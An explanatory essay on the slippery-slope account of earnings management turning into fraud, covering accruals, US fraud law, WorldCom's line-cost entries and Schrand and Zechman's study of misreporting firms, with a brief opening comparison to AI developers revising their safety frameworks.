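# The slippery slope from small earnings management to fraud, and whether AI developers' safety records fit it

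## Earnings management, fraud and the slippery-slope claim

The slippery-slope account of financial misreporting holds that a small first misstatement in a company's accounts makes later, larger ones more likely. *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting* (Schrand and Zechman, 2012) describes how this might happen. A manager makes an overly optimistic estimate, perhaps sincerely. When the expected results don't arrive, the manager deliberately misstates profit, in growing amounts, to cover the gap. If the account is right, many people responsible for serious misreporting never set out to commit it.

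People now ask the same question about AI developers. Several have published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that particular model capabilities require, and later revised them or missed their own deadlines. Outsiders rely on a developer's own judgement of uncertain risks, much as investors rely on a manager's estimates, so they struggle to tell an honest change of mind from the first in a series of lapses.

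### Why profit depends on estimates

A company's profit for a year is the income it earned that year minus the cost of earning it, but the cash often comes in or goes out in a different year. A firm may deliver goods in December and receive the money in March, or sell a machine this year and pay for repairs under its guarantee the next. Accountants handle this with accruals, which are entries that record income or costs in a different period from the cash and so depend on estimates.

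Bad debts are the plainest case of judgement in accounting. A firm that sells on credit knows that some customers will not pay, so it estimates the loss and records it before the bills fall due. A shop that accepts returns has to estimate how much of December's sales will come back in January. The timing of revenue also calls for judgement, because a software company may collect the full price on the day of sale and still owe the buyer support. Becker (2003), summarising an article by the accounting researchers Patricia Dechow and Douglas Skinner, describes such a company, which records part of each sale as unearned revenue and counts it as income later, as it provides the support. Its profit therefore varies less than its cash flow, and nobody has done anything wrong. Dechow and Skinner asked whether the same bookkeeping would become earnings management if the managers meant it to hit a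 profit forecast.

Some firms have more room for judgement in their accounts than others. *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* (Dechow, Ge and colleagues, 2011) measured that room by the share of "soft" assets, which are all assets except cash and property, plant and equipment. The value of soft assets such as unpaid customer bills and unsold stock depends on assumptions about the future. The share was high at firms that US regulators had accused of misstating their accounts.

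### One bad-debt estimate, made four ways

A hypothetical small firm sells furniture to cafés. At the end of the year its customers owe it $200,000, and its profit before any allowance for bad debts is $100,000. In past years 4% to 6% of such bills went unpaid, with an average of 5%.

A neutral bookkeeper applies the average. An optimistic but honest owner believes that the café trade is recovering and that only 3% will fail to pay. That belief may reflect optimistic bias, an unrealistically favourable view of an uncertain outcome. An aggressive manager sees no strong reason to prefer any figure between 4% and 6%, and picks 4% because the bank expects a profit of $92,000. A dishonest manager thinks 5% is right but records 3% with an invented reason.

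| Estimate | Share expected to go unpaid | Cost recorded | Reported profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Optimistic but honest | 3% | $6,000 | $94,000 |
| Aggressive within the rules | 4% | $8,000 | $92,000 |
| False | 3% | $6,000 | $94,000 |

The honest optimist and the liar publish identical accounts. The aggressive manager was aiming for a target, yet moved profit by less than the optimist, who had none. The size of the change in profit is therefore a poor guide to intent. Whatever the motive, if 5% of the bills do go unpaid, the missing cost will reduce a later year's profit, which accountants call a reversal.

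### Earnings management, misstatement and fraud

A misstatement is a figure or omission that makes the accounts depart from the accounting rules, which in the United States are the generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). It is material if it is big enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. A misstatement can be honest or deliberate, so if the evidence never supported 3%, the honest owner's accounts contain one too.

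Earnings management is the deliberate use of accounting choices to move reported profit towards a desired figure, whether or not those choices break the rules. The 4% estimate is earnings management without a misstatement. The liar's 3% is both earnings management and a misstatement. The owner's 3% is at worst a misstatement, because the owner was not aiming at any figure.

Researchers do not all use the term this way. *Earnings Management* reports that Dechow and Skinner confined it to distortion within GAAP and called distortion that breaks GAAP fraudulent accounting. Schrand and Zechman use it for intentional misstatements, and Dechow and colleagues treat earnings management, manipulation and misstatement as interchangeable. The claim that earnings management comes before fraud is therefore informative if "earnings management" covers only legal choices, but close to circular if it already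 means deliberate misstatement.

Fraud differs from error mainly in being intentional, according to *AS 2401*, the fraud standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for audits of US listed companies. Under *AS 2401*, fraud need not involve a grand plan. Managers may tell themselves that they are reading a complicated rule aggressively but defensibly, or that they will correct the misstatement once results improve. The standard lists three conditions that are generally present when fraud occurs: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and a way for those involved to rationalise the act. It also states that otherwise honest people can commit fraud under enough pressure.

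Auditors cannot observe intent directly, so they look for signs of it. The PCAOB standard includes a retrospective review, in which the auditor compares last year's estimates with what then happened. If the café supplier's allowance turned out too low five years running, the auditor would have reason to suspect bias, but could not yet say whether the managers had been optimistic or deceitful. Evidence that managers adjusted an estimate to reach a set profit target would point towards fraud, so even the 4% estimate, though defensible as a number, could draw an auditor's attention.

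Earnings management can involve small sums. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, announced one such case in *Atlanta-Based Pest Control Company, Former CFO Charged with Improper Earnings Management* (2022). In two quarters, the company, Rollins, cut its reserves (amounts set aside for expected costs) by enough to round its earnings per share up to the next cent and meet analysts' forecasts. According to the SEC's order, the finance chief directed the cuts without analysing whether US accounting rules (GAAP) allowed them. Rollins agreed to pay $8 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC did not list Rule 10b-5, the best-known US rule against securities fraud, among the violations.

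### Intent in US law

Rule 10b-5, titled *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* (1948) in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids schemes to defraud, untrue or misleading statements of material fact, and practices that operate as a fraud, all in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. Its ban on untrue statements does not mention the speaker's state of mind, so read literally it could apply to someone who sincerely believed an optimistic statement that was untrue.

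In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that investors who sue for damages under Rule 10b-5 must allege more than negligence. They must allege scienter, which the Court defined as "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". The president of a small Chicago brokerage had persuaded customers to pay into high-yield escrow accounts that did not exist, and had kept the money. When the scheme came to light, customers sued the brokerage's auditor, Ernst & Ernst, accusing it of negligence but expressly not of fraud. They argued that a proper audit would have discovered the president's ban on anyone else opening his mail, and that an inquiry into the ban would have exposed him. The Court found for the auditor. The justices conceded that parts of Rule 10b-5 could arguably cover innocent misstatements, but held that it could reach no further than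 the statute behind it, section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. They took that section's words "manipulative", "device" and "contrivance" to mean deliberate conduct.

In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the SEC, too, must prove an intent to deceive under section 10(b). It found no such requirement in section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers obtaining money through untrue statements. The SEC used that provision, among others, against Rollins. American law can thus penalise a misstatement without proof of an intent to deceive, but not under section 10(b).

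In 1976 the Court left open whether recklessness, which lies between intent and carelessness, counts as scienter. Lower courts have since accepted that it does, according to the literature review *Financial reporting fraud and other forms of misconduct*, but they disagree about the test. Some ask only whether the defendant departed in an extreme way from reasonable conduct. Most also ask whether the defendant knew, or must have known, of the danger of misleading investors. Courts could therefore disagree about whether a manager who half-suspects that 3% is too low, and avoids checking, is reckless.

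Before trial, private investors must also file a complaint that supports a "strong inference" of intent, as Schrand and Zechman explain. The Supreme Court's *Tellabs* decision requires that inference to be cogent and compelling when weighed against innocent explanations. Evidence of personal gain, such as insider trading, helps meet this standard more than a wish to meet an analyst's forecast does. Because the legal definition of fraud depends so much on provable motive, a weak fraud claim does not show that the manager was honest.

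### Enforcement releases

Much of the evidence on how misstatements develop comes from Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases (AAERs), which the SEC has published since 1982. They describe alleged accounting or auditing misconduct by a company, an officer or an auditor. The SEC issues them during or at the end of an investigation. Some concern lawsuits in federal court, and others concern the SEC's own administrative proceedings. The SEC's *Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases Archive 2019* (2019) warns that its list is not exhaustive.

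The number of releases doesn't show how many companies were involved. The 2019 archive lists nearly a hundred releases, many against individual accountants, including seven headed by the same accountant's name. Dechow and colleagues examined all 2,190 releases from 1982 to 2005 and identified 676 firms that had misstated at least one set of quarterly or annual accounts. They used the word "misstatement" rather than "fraud" because firms and managers typically neither admit nor deny the SEC's allegations.

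The releases are good evidence that something went wrong at the firms they name, because the SEC has a limited budget and picks cases in which it has strong evidence, often after the company has corrected its accounts or an insider has come forward. The releases are much weaker evidence about misstatement in general. Many firms that manipulate profit probably escape notice, and the SEC may prefer cases in which the share price collapsed, since the losses to investors are easier to identify. This selection is a problem for the slippery-slope account because a manager who overstated profit slightly, had a good year and quietly absorbed the reversal would be unlikely to appear in a release.

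### Five claims in one

The slippery-slope account bundles together several statements about managers and the people who watch them:

1. Many misstatements start small, and some of them start honestly.
2. Misstatements grow from one period to the next.
3. The early misstatement causes the later ones, which would otherwise have been less likely or smaller.
4. People do more wrong when temptation rises in steps than when it arrives at full size.
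5. Auditors, directors and other observers tend to miss misconduct that grows gradually.

Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true, and they need different evidence. Company records can show how large a misstatement was at the start and whether it grew. To show causation, a researcher also needs some idea of what would have happened without the first misstatement. The claims about gradual temptation and inattentive observers concern human behaviour more generally, so experimenters can test them on volunteers with no accounting experience.

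Misstatements can grow without the earlier ones causing the later ones. Suppose the café supplier loses more business every year and its manager hides each year's shortfall. The misstatements would rise with the losses, even if the manager could start every January with clean books. Earlier misstatements could also cause later ones without any special psychology of small steps, because the reversal of an earlier misstatement might by itself put enough pressure on a manager to misstate again. Volunteers might cheat more when temptation rises slowly, even if most corporate frauds begin at full size. Auditors might be poor at noticing gradual change, even if misconduct seldom grows.

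The slippery-slope account depends on the claim that small manipulations cause larger ones. If that were true, we would expect the amounts to start small and grow, but a worsening business or a persistently dishonest manager could produce the same pattern.

### The argument of the same name

"Slippery slope" is also the name of a form of argument, in which a first step leads through a series of inescapable consequences to a disastrous outcome (Walton, 1992). Many textbooks on reasoning class it as a fallacy, but Walton considers some uses reasonable because they can shift the burden of proof onto the person who wants to take the step. In *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, Walton (2015) offers a general scheme for recognising such arguments and gives an example that looks sound.

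A finance director who refuses to lower the bad-debt estimate from 5% to 4% because fraud starts that way is using the slippery-slope argument, rejecting a first step for fear of the last one. The causal account is a descriptive claim about how often small earnings management leads to fraud and why, and it can be true even if fraud is not inevitable. If shading an estimate raised the chance of later fraud from one in a thousand to three in a thousand, the account would be true, yet almost every manager who did it would still never commit fraud. The finance director's argument depends on the causal account, but it also requires the added risk to be large enough, or the outcome bad enough, to outweigh what the firm would gain from the lower estimate.

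## How one overestimate creates pressure for a larger one

A manager who overstates profit this year makes next year's target harder to reach. If the café furniture supplier set aside $4,000 too little for unpaid bills, the reversal takes that $4,000 off the following year's profit. To report the same profit again, the manager has to make up that $4,000 as well as any new shortfall. Some people may also talk themselves into bigger misstatements (moral disengagement), but the reversal creates pressure for a larger overstatement even if their character doesn't change.

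### The arithmetic of reversal

The amount a manager needs to add depends on the profit target, on the reversal, and on unmanaged income, which is the profit the firm would have reported without any misstatement:

**new overstatement needed = target − unmanaged income + reversal of last year's overstatement**

Suppose the target is 100, unmanaged income is 95 every year, and each overstatement reverses in full a year later.

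| Year | Target | Unmanaged income | Reversal | New overstatement needed | Overstatement of the year's profit | Accumulated overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 95 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 15 |

The new entries triple, but reported profit is too high by the same 5 each year, because the rest of each new entry cancels the reversal of the last one. The overstatement accumulates on the balance sheet, the list of what the firm owns and owes, perhaps as bills that customers will never pay. So "the misstatement grew" can be true of the entries and the balance sheet even when the error in annual profit stays the same.

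Schrand and Zechman found that misstatements grew at the firms they studied. They reconstructed the amounts from enforcement releases and restated accounts. Restated accounts show how much each year's profit was overstated, and the reversal of earlier overstatements would not by itself change that figure from year to year. For it to grow, profits must also fall or targets rise.

Suppose unmanaged income recovers to 105 in year two. The manager then needs a new overestimate of 100 − 105 + 5 = 0. The extra income offsets the reversal, so the firm reports 100 and the balance sheet is correct again. The only trace is that year two's reported income is 5 too low, which nobody has much reason to investigate. An optimistic manager expects a recovery like this, and presumably it often happens.

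A rising target makes the overstatement grow faster. If unmanaged income stays at 95 while the targets are 100, 105 and 110, the manager needs new entries of 5, 15 and 30. Annual profit is too high by 5, 10 and 15, so the accumulated overstatement reaches 30 after three years, twice what it was with a constant target.

The pressure also depends on how quickly an overestimate reverses. A bad debt comes to light within months. If a manager instead capitalises an everyday cost, recording it as a long-lived asset, the cost returns slowly as depreciation, the yearly charge for using up an asset. With a ten-year life and the original constant target, the entries needed are 5, 5.5 and about 6.1 instead of 5, 10 and 15. Slow reversal eases the pressure in any one year, but after three years the manager still has an accumulated overstatement of 15 to make up.

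### Targets built on false figures

An analyst who sees a profit of 100 will probably forecast at least 100 for next year. If the firm had reported 95, the forecast might have been 95, and the manager would have had nothing to hide. An overstatement can therefore raise both the reversal and the target in the formula. Schrand and Zechman include both pressures in their account.

Managers care about meeting analysts' forecasts because investors react strongly to whether they do. According to figures cited in Jensen's *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity*, the shares of companies that beat the consensus forecast for a quarter outperformed those of similar-sized companies by an average of 5.5% over that quarter, while the shares of companies that fell short underperformed by about 5%.

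Jensen argued that the pressure is worst where the share price is far above what the business is worth, by 100% or 1,000% rather than a few per cent. Such a company can earn enough to justify its price only by luck. Its managers first use up the sound ways of raising profit. They then buy other companies with their expensive shares, or spend on doubtful projects that investors like, and eventually some of them turn to accounting manipulation and fraud. If a chief executive proposed to bring the share price down, the board would probably say it could find someone else for the job. In the formula, overvaluation puts the target far above unmanaged income from the start, so the entries would be large even without a reversal.

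Jensen's way of recognising overvaluation is partly circular. He treats managers having manipulated the accounts as proof that they knew their shares were overvalued, so no accounting fraud could count against the theory. Researchers who measure overvaluation separately have found limited support for the theory. In *Overvaluation and earnings management*, Duong and Pescetto (2019) found that substantially overvalued firms inflated profit through their accruals, while moderately overvalued firms did not.

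### When the permitted choices run out

A manager can stretch an estimate only so far. Suppose the café supplier's customers owe $200,000 at the end of every year, 5% of it goes unpaid, and profit before bad debts is always $100,000. The manager wants to report $94,000 instead of the true $90,000. In year one, an allowance of 3% produces that figure. In year two, the manager has to cut the allowance to 1% to offset the $4,000 reversal. In year three, the reversal is $8,000, and even an allowance of zero leaves profit at $92,000. By then an auditor may well have asked why a firm that always loses 5% expects to lose 1%.

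Barton and Simko (2002) tested this idea on 3,649 firms between 1993 and 1999 in *The balance sheet as an earnings management constraint*. They reasoned that a balance sheet accumulates the effects of past accounting choices, so a firm that already overstates its net assets has less room for further optimistic choices. As they predicted, firms that scored higher on their measure of overstatement were less likely to beat forecasts by a wide margin or to miss them only narrowly. In *Bloated balance sheet, earnings management, and forecast guidance*, Ho, Liu and Ouyang describe this measure as net operating assets at the start of the period relative to sales. It is a rough sign of past manipulation, since a firm that has just built a factory would also score high.

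Barton and Simko's result counts against a simple version of the slippery slope, in which managers with no room left within the rules always break them to keep hitting their forecasts. If that were true, the pattern should not have appeared. At least some of these managers must have reported a disappointing number. Ho and colleagues asked whether managers in this position switch to other methods, such as talking analysts' forecasts down, which would lower the target and remove the need for a bigger entry.

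Other managers go further. Badertscher (2011), in *Overvaluation and the Choice of Alternative Earnings Management Mechanisms*, found that managers did more earnings management in total the longer their firm stayed overvalued. They started with accruals and then moved to real transactions (changes to the business itself, such as cutting advertising to lift this year's profit). Firms overvalued for longer were also more likely to break the accounting rules (GAAP).

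One would expect this order if managers use up the permitted choices first, but causation could run the other way, because a firm that successfully misstates its profit will tend to stay overvalued for longer. The order may also differ between firms. In a survey of 401 finance chiefs that Jensen reproduces, 80% said their company might cut discretionary spending, such as research or maintenance, to reach a profit target. Only about 40% would book revenue early, even where GAAP allowed it. These executives described what they might do near the end of a quarter, whereas Badertscher studied what managers did at overvalued firms.

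### WorldCom's line costs, quarter by quarter

WorldCom, once the second-largest US telecommunications provider, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, weeks after admitting to false accounts. In *Report of Investigation*, a special committee of its board (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) counted more than $9 billion in false or unsupported entries. Most were reductions in reported "line costs", the fees for carrying calls and data over networks, many of them owned by other companies. Managers wanted to report line costs of about 42% of revenue, but the true share was typically above 50%.

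They used two main methods. In 1999 and 2000 they released accruals, taking money the company had set aside for bills it had yet to pay and counting it against current costs. From early 2001 they capitalised line costs, recording everyday fees as if they were equipment purchases. The table's totals include small corrections in both directions, so the rows do not add up exactly.

| Quarter | Accrual releases and other entries ($ million) | Capitalised line costs ($ million) | All improper reductions ($ million) |
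|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 1999 | 40 | – | 103 |
| Q3 1999 | 131 | – | 140 |
| Q4 1999 | 329 | – | 396 |
| Q1 2000 | 493 | – | 493 |
| Q2 2000 | 679 | – | 683 |
| Q3 2000 | 828 | – | 832 |
| Q4 2000 | 797 | – | 862 |
| Q1 2001 | 227 | 544 | 771 |
| Q2 2001 | 50 | 560 | 606 |
| Q3 2001 | – | 743 | 744 |
| Q4 2001 | 100 | 841 | 942 |
| Q1 2002 | – | 818 | 798 |

The total rose every quarter until the end of 2000, to more than eight times its starting level, and then moved up and down without a clear trend. The capitalised costs alone rose by 55% during 2001 and then fell slightly, but even that rise depends on which entries are counted. The company's first tally, in WorldCom's *Revised Statement Pursuant to Section 21(a)(1)* of July 2002, treated all the 2001 and 2002 entries as transfers to capital accounts and gave quarterly figures of $771 million, $610 million, $743 million, $931 million and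 $797 million. The rise from a first-quarter figure of $544 million appeared only when the committee separated out the other entries, chiefly a $227 million accrual release in that quarter.

Reversal explains little of the rise in the costs WorldCom capitalised each quarter in 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *WorldCom* notes that these costs would have lowered profit in later years through depreciation if nobody had detected them. But depreciation is slow, and WorldCom did not begin it until late August 2001. Even if the company had written the costs off over only five years, the $1.85 billion it capitalised in the first three quarters would have reduced fourth-quarter profit by about $92 million, while the amount it capitalised per quarter rose by $297 million between the first quarter and the fourth.

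The accrual releases apparently did not have to reverse any faster, even though the bills were due within months. WorldCom paid old bills from the same accounts to which it kept adding new estimates, so a shortfall could apparently remain until someone chose to rebuild the balance. From July 2001 the company put $4 million a month back into the international accounts, or $44 million by the following May, after releasing nearly $1.2 billion from them. Some of the domestic releases may never have needed reversing. The group that managed those accounts had been hoarding surplus accruals to smooth its results, and it believed that enough remained after the releases in 1999 and 2000 to pay the bills.

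A simpler explanation for the growing amounts is that the business was getting worse. WorldCom had signed long leases for network capacity that its customers turned out not to need, and competition was forcing prices down. Sprint, a rival in the same market, reported line costs that averaged over 49% of revenue. A finance chief who had promised to keep line costs at 42% would have had much the same gap to hide in 2001, even if the books had been clean at the start of the year.

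But the promise came partly from the earlier misstatements. In early 2001 the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, and the controller, David Myers, told managers to bring line costs back to 41% of revenue, their level in the first quarter of 2000. WorldCom had reached that figure by releasing accruals. The chief operating officer pointed out that those accruals were gone and asked whether the goal was the ratio with or without adjustments. Myers replied that it was the ratio the company had reported to the public. Staff calculated that this would require cutting domestic line costs by $1.5 billion a year and domestic internet line costs by another $700 million, and they considered the plan a fantasy. This is good evidence that earlier misstatements led to later ones, mainly because the false results of 2000 became the target for 2001 and not through reversal.

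WorldCom also ran out of easier methods. In July 2000 an accounting manager suggested capitalising the cost of unused network capacity, but Myers and the head of general accounting rejected the idea because they could find no support for it in the accounting rules. By the end of the year the company had used up most of its spare accruals. On April 17, 2001 operating managers reported that they could not cut costs enough. Three days later the accounting staff began booking the entries, and on April 26 WorldCom announced a ratio of 42%.

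This only loosely fits Badertscher's sequence, in which managers start within the rules, because the committee considered the accrual releases improper too. But the justification for the releases did deteriorate early on. When the company released $31 million of international accruals for the third quarter of 1999, the director responsible believed that rate changes in India and Mexico had left a surplus of about that size. The next quarter's largest release was $239 million, and the only support on file was a Post-it note with the amount written on it. For the first quarter of 2000 the figure was $370 million, and the three responsible managers the committee interviewed about it had all thought it inappropriate at the time.

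### The price of stopping

Myers later told WorldCom's new auditors that the capitalisation was wrong but had been difficult to stop once it started. Schrand and Zechman likewise describe managers who are "compelled" to misstate. In the earlier example, the manager has a target of 100. If the manager stops making entries in year two, the firm reports 90, which is unmanaged income of 95 minus the reversal of 5. If the manager waits until year four, the firm reports 80, and investors see profit fall by a fifth although the business has not changed.

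The manager could instead correct the old accounts openly, which would avoid reducing this year's profit but invite questions about who knew what. If the first estimate was honest, disclosing the error in year two is fairly easy, because companies revise estimates all the time and the rules let them record the correction in the year they learn better. After a deliberate second entry, disclosure means admitting to a deliberate misstatement, which carries legal risk. Disclosure therefore probably becomes much harder at that point, when the amounts may still be small.

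WorldCom's executives had seen its shares fall by 20.3% in a day after the company cut its forecast of revenue growth from 12% to between 7% and 9% on November 1, 2000. If the company had not capitalised line costs, it would have reported a pre-tax loss in three of the next five quarters. The chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had borrowed heavily against his shares and would have faced demands for repayment if the price kept falling. The committee could not interview Ebbers, Sullivan or Myers, so it could not say how much each of these pressures influenced them, but the forecast cut shows that the company could choose to give investors bad news.

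Other employees resisted, though they too were under pressure. The acting finance chief of one subsidiary refused to release $50 million of accruals, even after Myers threatened to fly in and book the entry himself. The head of finance for the wireless division repeatedly refused a $150 million entry. By late 2001, staff in two departments were refusing to process the capitalised costs, although many employees feared for their jobs. Headquarters usually found someone else to make the entries, and nobody took effective action to stop them until the spring of 2002. Still, these refusals make it hard to argue that the people who gave the orders had no alternative.

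Sullivan also had a plan for ending the misstatements without admitting to them. His comments suggested that he meant to write off the inflated assets as part of a large restructuring charge later in 2002, and that June he told the board's audit committee that he had planned a writedown for the second quarter. The company had already announced that it would write off $15 billion to $20 billion of goodwill, the premium it had paid for acquisitions, so investors might not have noticed a few billion more. WorldCom's internal auditors found the entries first. A manager who expects to hide the whole problem in one year's writedowns may find it easier to keep misstating results until then.

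Jensen called the earnings game "nearly impossible to stop", but he also insisted that Enron's managers had a choice. He guessed that the company was really worth about $30 billion when its market value peaked at $70 billion. Its managers could have helped investors lower their expectations, at the cost of $40 billion in share value that was going to disappear anyway. He argued that they destroyed the $30 billion business as well by trying to defend that $40 billion.

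## How misstatements began at 49 firms the SEC acted against

WorldCom is a single, spectacular case, so it can't show how misstatements usually begin. To find out, Schrand and Zechman read the SEC's enforcement releases on 49 companies. They concluded that about a quarter of the cases looked like deliberate fraud for personal gain. They argued that in the other three quarters, the first misstatement reflected an optimistic bias that was "not necessarily intentional".

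The firms came from a list in *Is There a Link between Executive Equity Incentives and Accounting Fraud?* (Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew, 2006), which found no consistent evidence of such a link. The list held 50 firms that had executive pay data and at least one SEC release between January 1996 and November 2003. Schrand and Zechman dropped one, Thor Industries, because the SEC had accused a subsidiary's controller of altering the accounts to hide his own theft from head office. They used SEC releases rather than restatements in general because earlier research suggested that 76% of restatements in 2002–2005 corrected errors. Their sample therefore leaves out most managers who made an honest mistake and then admitted it.

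### Sorting the cases by motive

Each of the two researchers read every release, and they divided the cases into 13 frauds and 36 cases of misreporting. In each fraud case, the main motive given in the releases was personal gain through insider trading or higher pay, and the SEC made at least one executive hand back the proceeds. In 26 of the misreporting cases, the main motive was to meet a budget, an analysts' forecast or investors' expectations. In six, it was to lift the share price before the company raised money. In the last four, it was something else, such as influencing a merger or hiding bad business decisions.

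At least one executive went to prison in over 45% of the fraud cases, with a median sentence of 45 months, and in 14% of the misreporting cases, with a median of 21 months. That 14% is about five of 36 cases, so even the misreporting group includes conduct that courts treated as criminal.

The criterion identifies who profited, which helps predict whether a fraud claim would succeed in court. It is much less useful for determining how the misstatement began or whether the managers knew the figures were false. A finance chief who invents customers to meet a forecast but never sells a share counts as a misreporter. The SEC alleged fictitious revenue in a third of the misreporting cases and just over half of the fraud cases, a difference that was not statistically significant. An invented sale is hard to explain as an optimistic estimate, although some of these managers may have started with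 estimates and invented sales later.

The labels also affect what the results can show about fraud. Erickson and colleagues had described all the firms on their list as accused of accounting fraud. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, reported on an early draft by Schrand and Zechman titled "Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Fraud". The version published in a journal replaced "fraud" in the title with "financial misreporting". The new title fits better, because the gradual pattern they describe belongs to the 36 cases they do not call fraud.

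### Unlucky or too optimistic?

Suppose every manager in an industry makes equally optimistic estimates. Most then have a decent year, and nobody notices the optimism. A few have a bad year because of bad luck, not greater optimism, and start misstating profit to cover the gap.

To test this explanation, Schrand and Zechman paired each misreporting firm with one of similar size in the same industry that had no release during the period. For 19 of the 36 firms, they found a partner in the same narrow industry class with total assets within 10%. For the rest, they accepted a broader class. They then compared unmanaged income, using restated accounts for the misreporting firms and published accounts for their partners. The table gives the median changes, with the number of misreporting or fraud firms in brackets. The "clean" year is the one before the alleged misstatement began.

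| Median change | Misreporting firms | Matched firms | Fraud firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanaged income, clean year to year 1 | −38% (24) | −31% | −143% (8) |
| Unmanaged income, year 1 to year 2 | −51% (18) | +36% | −4% (6) |
| Unmanaged income, year 2 to year 3 | −68% (6) | +11% | +13% (3) |
| Misstatement, year 1 to year 2 | +18% (21) | – | +71% (6) |
| Misstatement, year 2 to year 3 | +26% (9) | – | +23% (4) |

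In the first year, unmanaged income fell by 38% at the median misreporting firm and by 31% at the median matched firm. The declines were similar, but only the misreporting firms published profits that hid them, so a bad year alone doesn't explain the misreporting. Schrand and Zechman infer that the managers who misreported were more optimistic than those at the matched firms.

This inference is weaker than it looks, because how an optimistic estimate turns out depends mostly on the following year. In year two, unmanaged income fell by another 51% at the median misreporting firm but rose by 36% at the median matched firm. The researchers discounted this gap because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.20), but with 18 firms and such erratic percentages, a test could easily miss a real difference. The gap was significant when they compared dollar amounts (p = 0.04), with median unmanaged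 income in year two at about zero for the misreporting firms and $9 million for the matched firms. Some managers at the matched firms may have made equally optimistic estimates in year one and then had a recovery that made up for them.

If two firms have the same bad year and only one hides it, the manager who hid it may have been more hopeful or just more willing to deceive. The comparison was not designed to rule out the second explanation.

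A third possibility is that the matched firms' managers were just as optimistic, but their boards kept that optimism from affecting the accounts. Schrand and Zechman could compare oversight at 23 misreporting firms and 23 matched firms. In both groups, about 70% of firms had at least one shareholder with more than 5% of the stock, and the typical board had seven or eight members. The only hint of a difference was that outside directors at the misreporting firms sat on more other boards, so they may have had less time. Because the sample was small and the measures were crude, Schrand and Zechman were reluctant to conclude that monitoring made no difference.

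### How fast the misstatements grew

The median misstatement at the misreporting firms grew by 18% from the first year to the second and by 26% from the second to the third. Misstatements are measured by comparing the annual profit a firm reported with the profit in its restated accounts, so reversals alone would not make them grow.

Worsening business probably explains part of the growth in misstatements. Unmanaged income at the median misreporting firm halved in year two, so its managers would have had more to hide that year even if they had not misstated earnings before.

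Growth of 18% is also fairly modest, since it means the first year's misstatement was already about 85% as large as the second year's. Because 18% is a median, misstatements at half of the firms grew more slowly than that or shrank. At WorldCom, by contrast, the improper reductions in line costs more than quadrupled between 1999 and 2000. Schrand and Zechman call the first amount "relatively small", but they published only growth rates, not the amounts, so readers cannot check how small it was compared with the firm's profit. The figures are also annual, so a misstatement could have started small and grown within the first year.

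The 26% comes from only nine firms, and they aren't a random sample, because firms whose managers stopped or were caught within two years had already dropped out. The researchers therefore advise caution with the third year. The two rates also describe different sets of firms, so multiplying them together would be a mistake.

Fraud cases followed a different course. In the first year, unmanaged income at the median firm fell by 143%, the equivalent of going from a profit of $100 to a loss of $43. It then roughly levelled off, yet the executives kept misstating. Schrand and Zechman contradict themselves about the amounts, writing in one place that these misstatements show no increasing pattern and in another that the executives increased them despite better results. The median increases they report are 71% and then 23%. These come from six firms and then four, too few to establish a steady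 pattern, but they give no reason to think that frauds grow less than misreporting does. If frauds grow at least as much, a growing misstatement is not a sign that it began honestly.

The fraud group includes several of the most famous scandals. Schrand and Zechman name Enron, the hospital operator HealthSouth, the conglomerate Tyco and the cable company Adelphia. People often say that such companies, especially Enron and HealthSouth, slid from small adjustments into huge deceptions. That may be true, since people seeking personal gain can also proceed by small steps. But these companies don't illustrate the path that the researchers found in the other 36 cases, where an optimistic manager gets into difficulty without setting out to profit.

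### Searching for overconfidence

If the misreporting managers were more optimistic, their optimism should also show in other ways. Schrand and Zechman proposed that the cause was overconfidence, a lasting trait, and compared 75 accused executives at the misreporting firms with 70 people in similar jobs at the matched firms.

The clearest difference was in pay. In the clean year, the median accused executive earned a salary of about $220,000 and a bonus of about $25,000, while the median counterpart earned about $255,000 and $165,000. These figures are converted from the published logarithms. The researchers treated lower bonuses as a sign of slight overconfidence, based on economic models in which slightly overconfident managers need less of a bonus because they already believe that hard work will pay off. In the same models, extremely overconfident managers want more performance pay because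 they overrate their chance of earning it. The researchers linked extreme overconfidence to narcissism and expected to find it in the fraud cases. Executives whom the SEC accused of enriching themselves did have larger bonuses than the misreporters.

Pay is weak evidence of what anyone believed, because the models are consistent with both low and high bonuses. A small bonus may just mean that the manager had missed the previous year's targets. But the accused executives had smaller bonuses than their counterparts, which is evidence against the simple explanation that large bonuses drove people to misreport.

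Hiring is stronger evidence because it costs money. In the clean year, the median misreporting firm increased its workforce by 28%, compared with 11% at the matched firms. In the first year of the misstatement, with income falling, the figures were 8% and 6%, and only 28% of the misreporting firms cut staff, compared with 40% of the matched firms. A manager who expected the decline to continue would have had good reason to stop hiring. But the misreporting firms were younger and had issued more shares, so they may have been hiring because they were growing and had money to spend. A manager hiding a decline would also avoid layoffs, which might alarm investors.

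Other traits gave little support for overconfidence as an explanation. The two groups did not differ significantly in education, age, sex or how many were qualified accountants. Schrand and Zechman argue that long service should go with overconfidence, because people who have spent years at a firm feel more in control of it. But the accused executives had served for less time, 4.9 years on average against 9.75. The researchers call the evidence from this sample mixed.

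They then turned to two larger samples. The first had 92 software and hardware companies, eight of which had received a release between 1992 and 2004. Chief executives were scored as overconfident if they earned far more than the next-best-paid executive. A second version of the score added points for the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, with the most points for a portrait of the chief executive alone that filled at least half a page. Companies whose chief executives scored higher were more likely to have received a release. The pay gap accounted for most of this association, and the photograph had no significant effect of its own.

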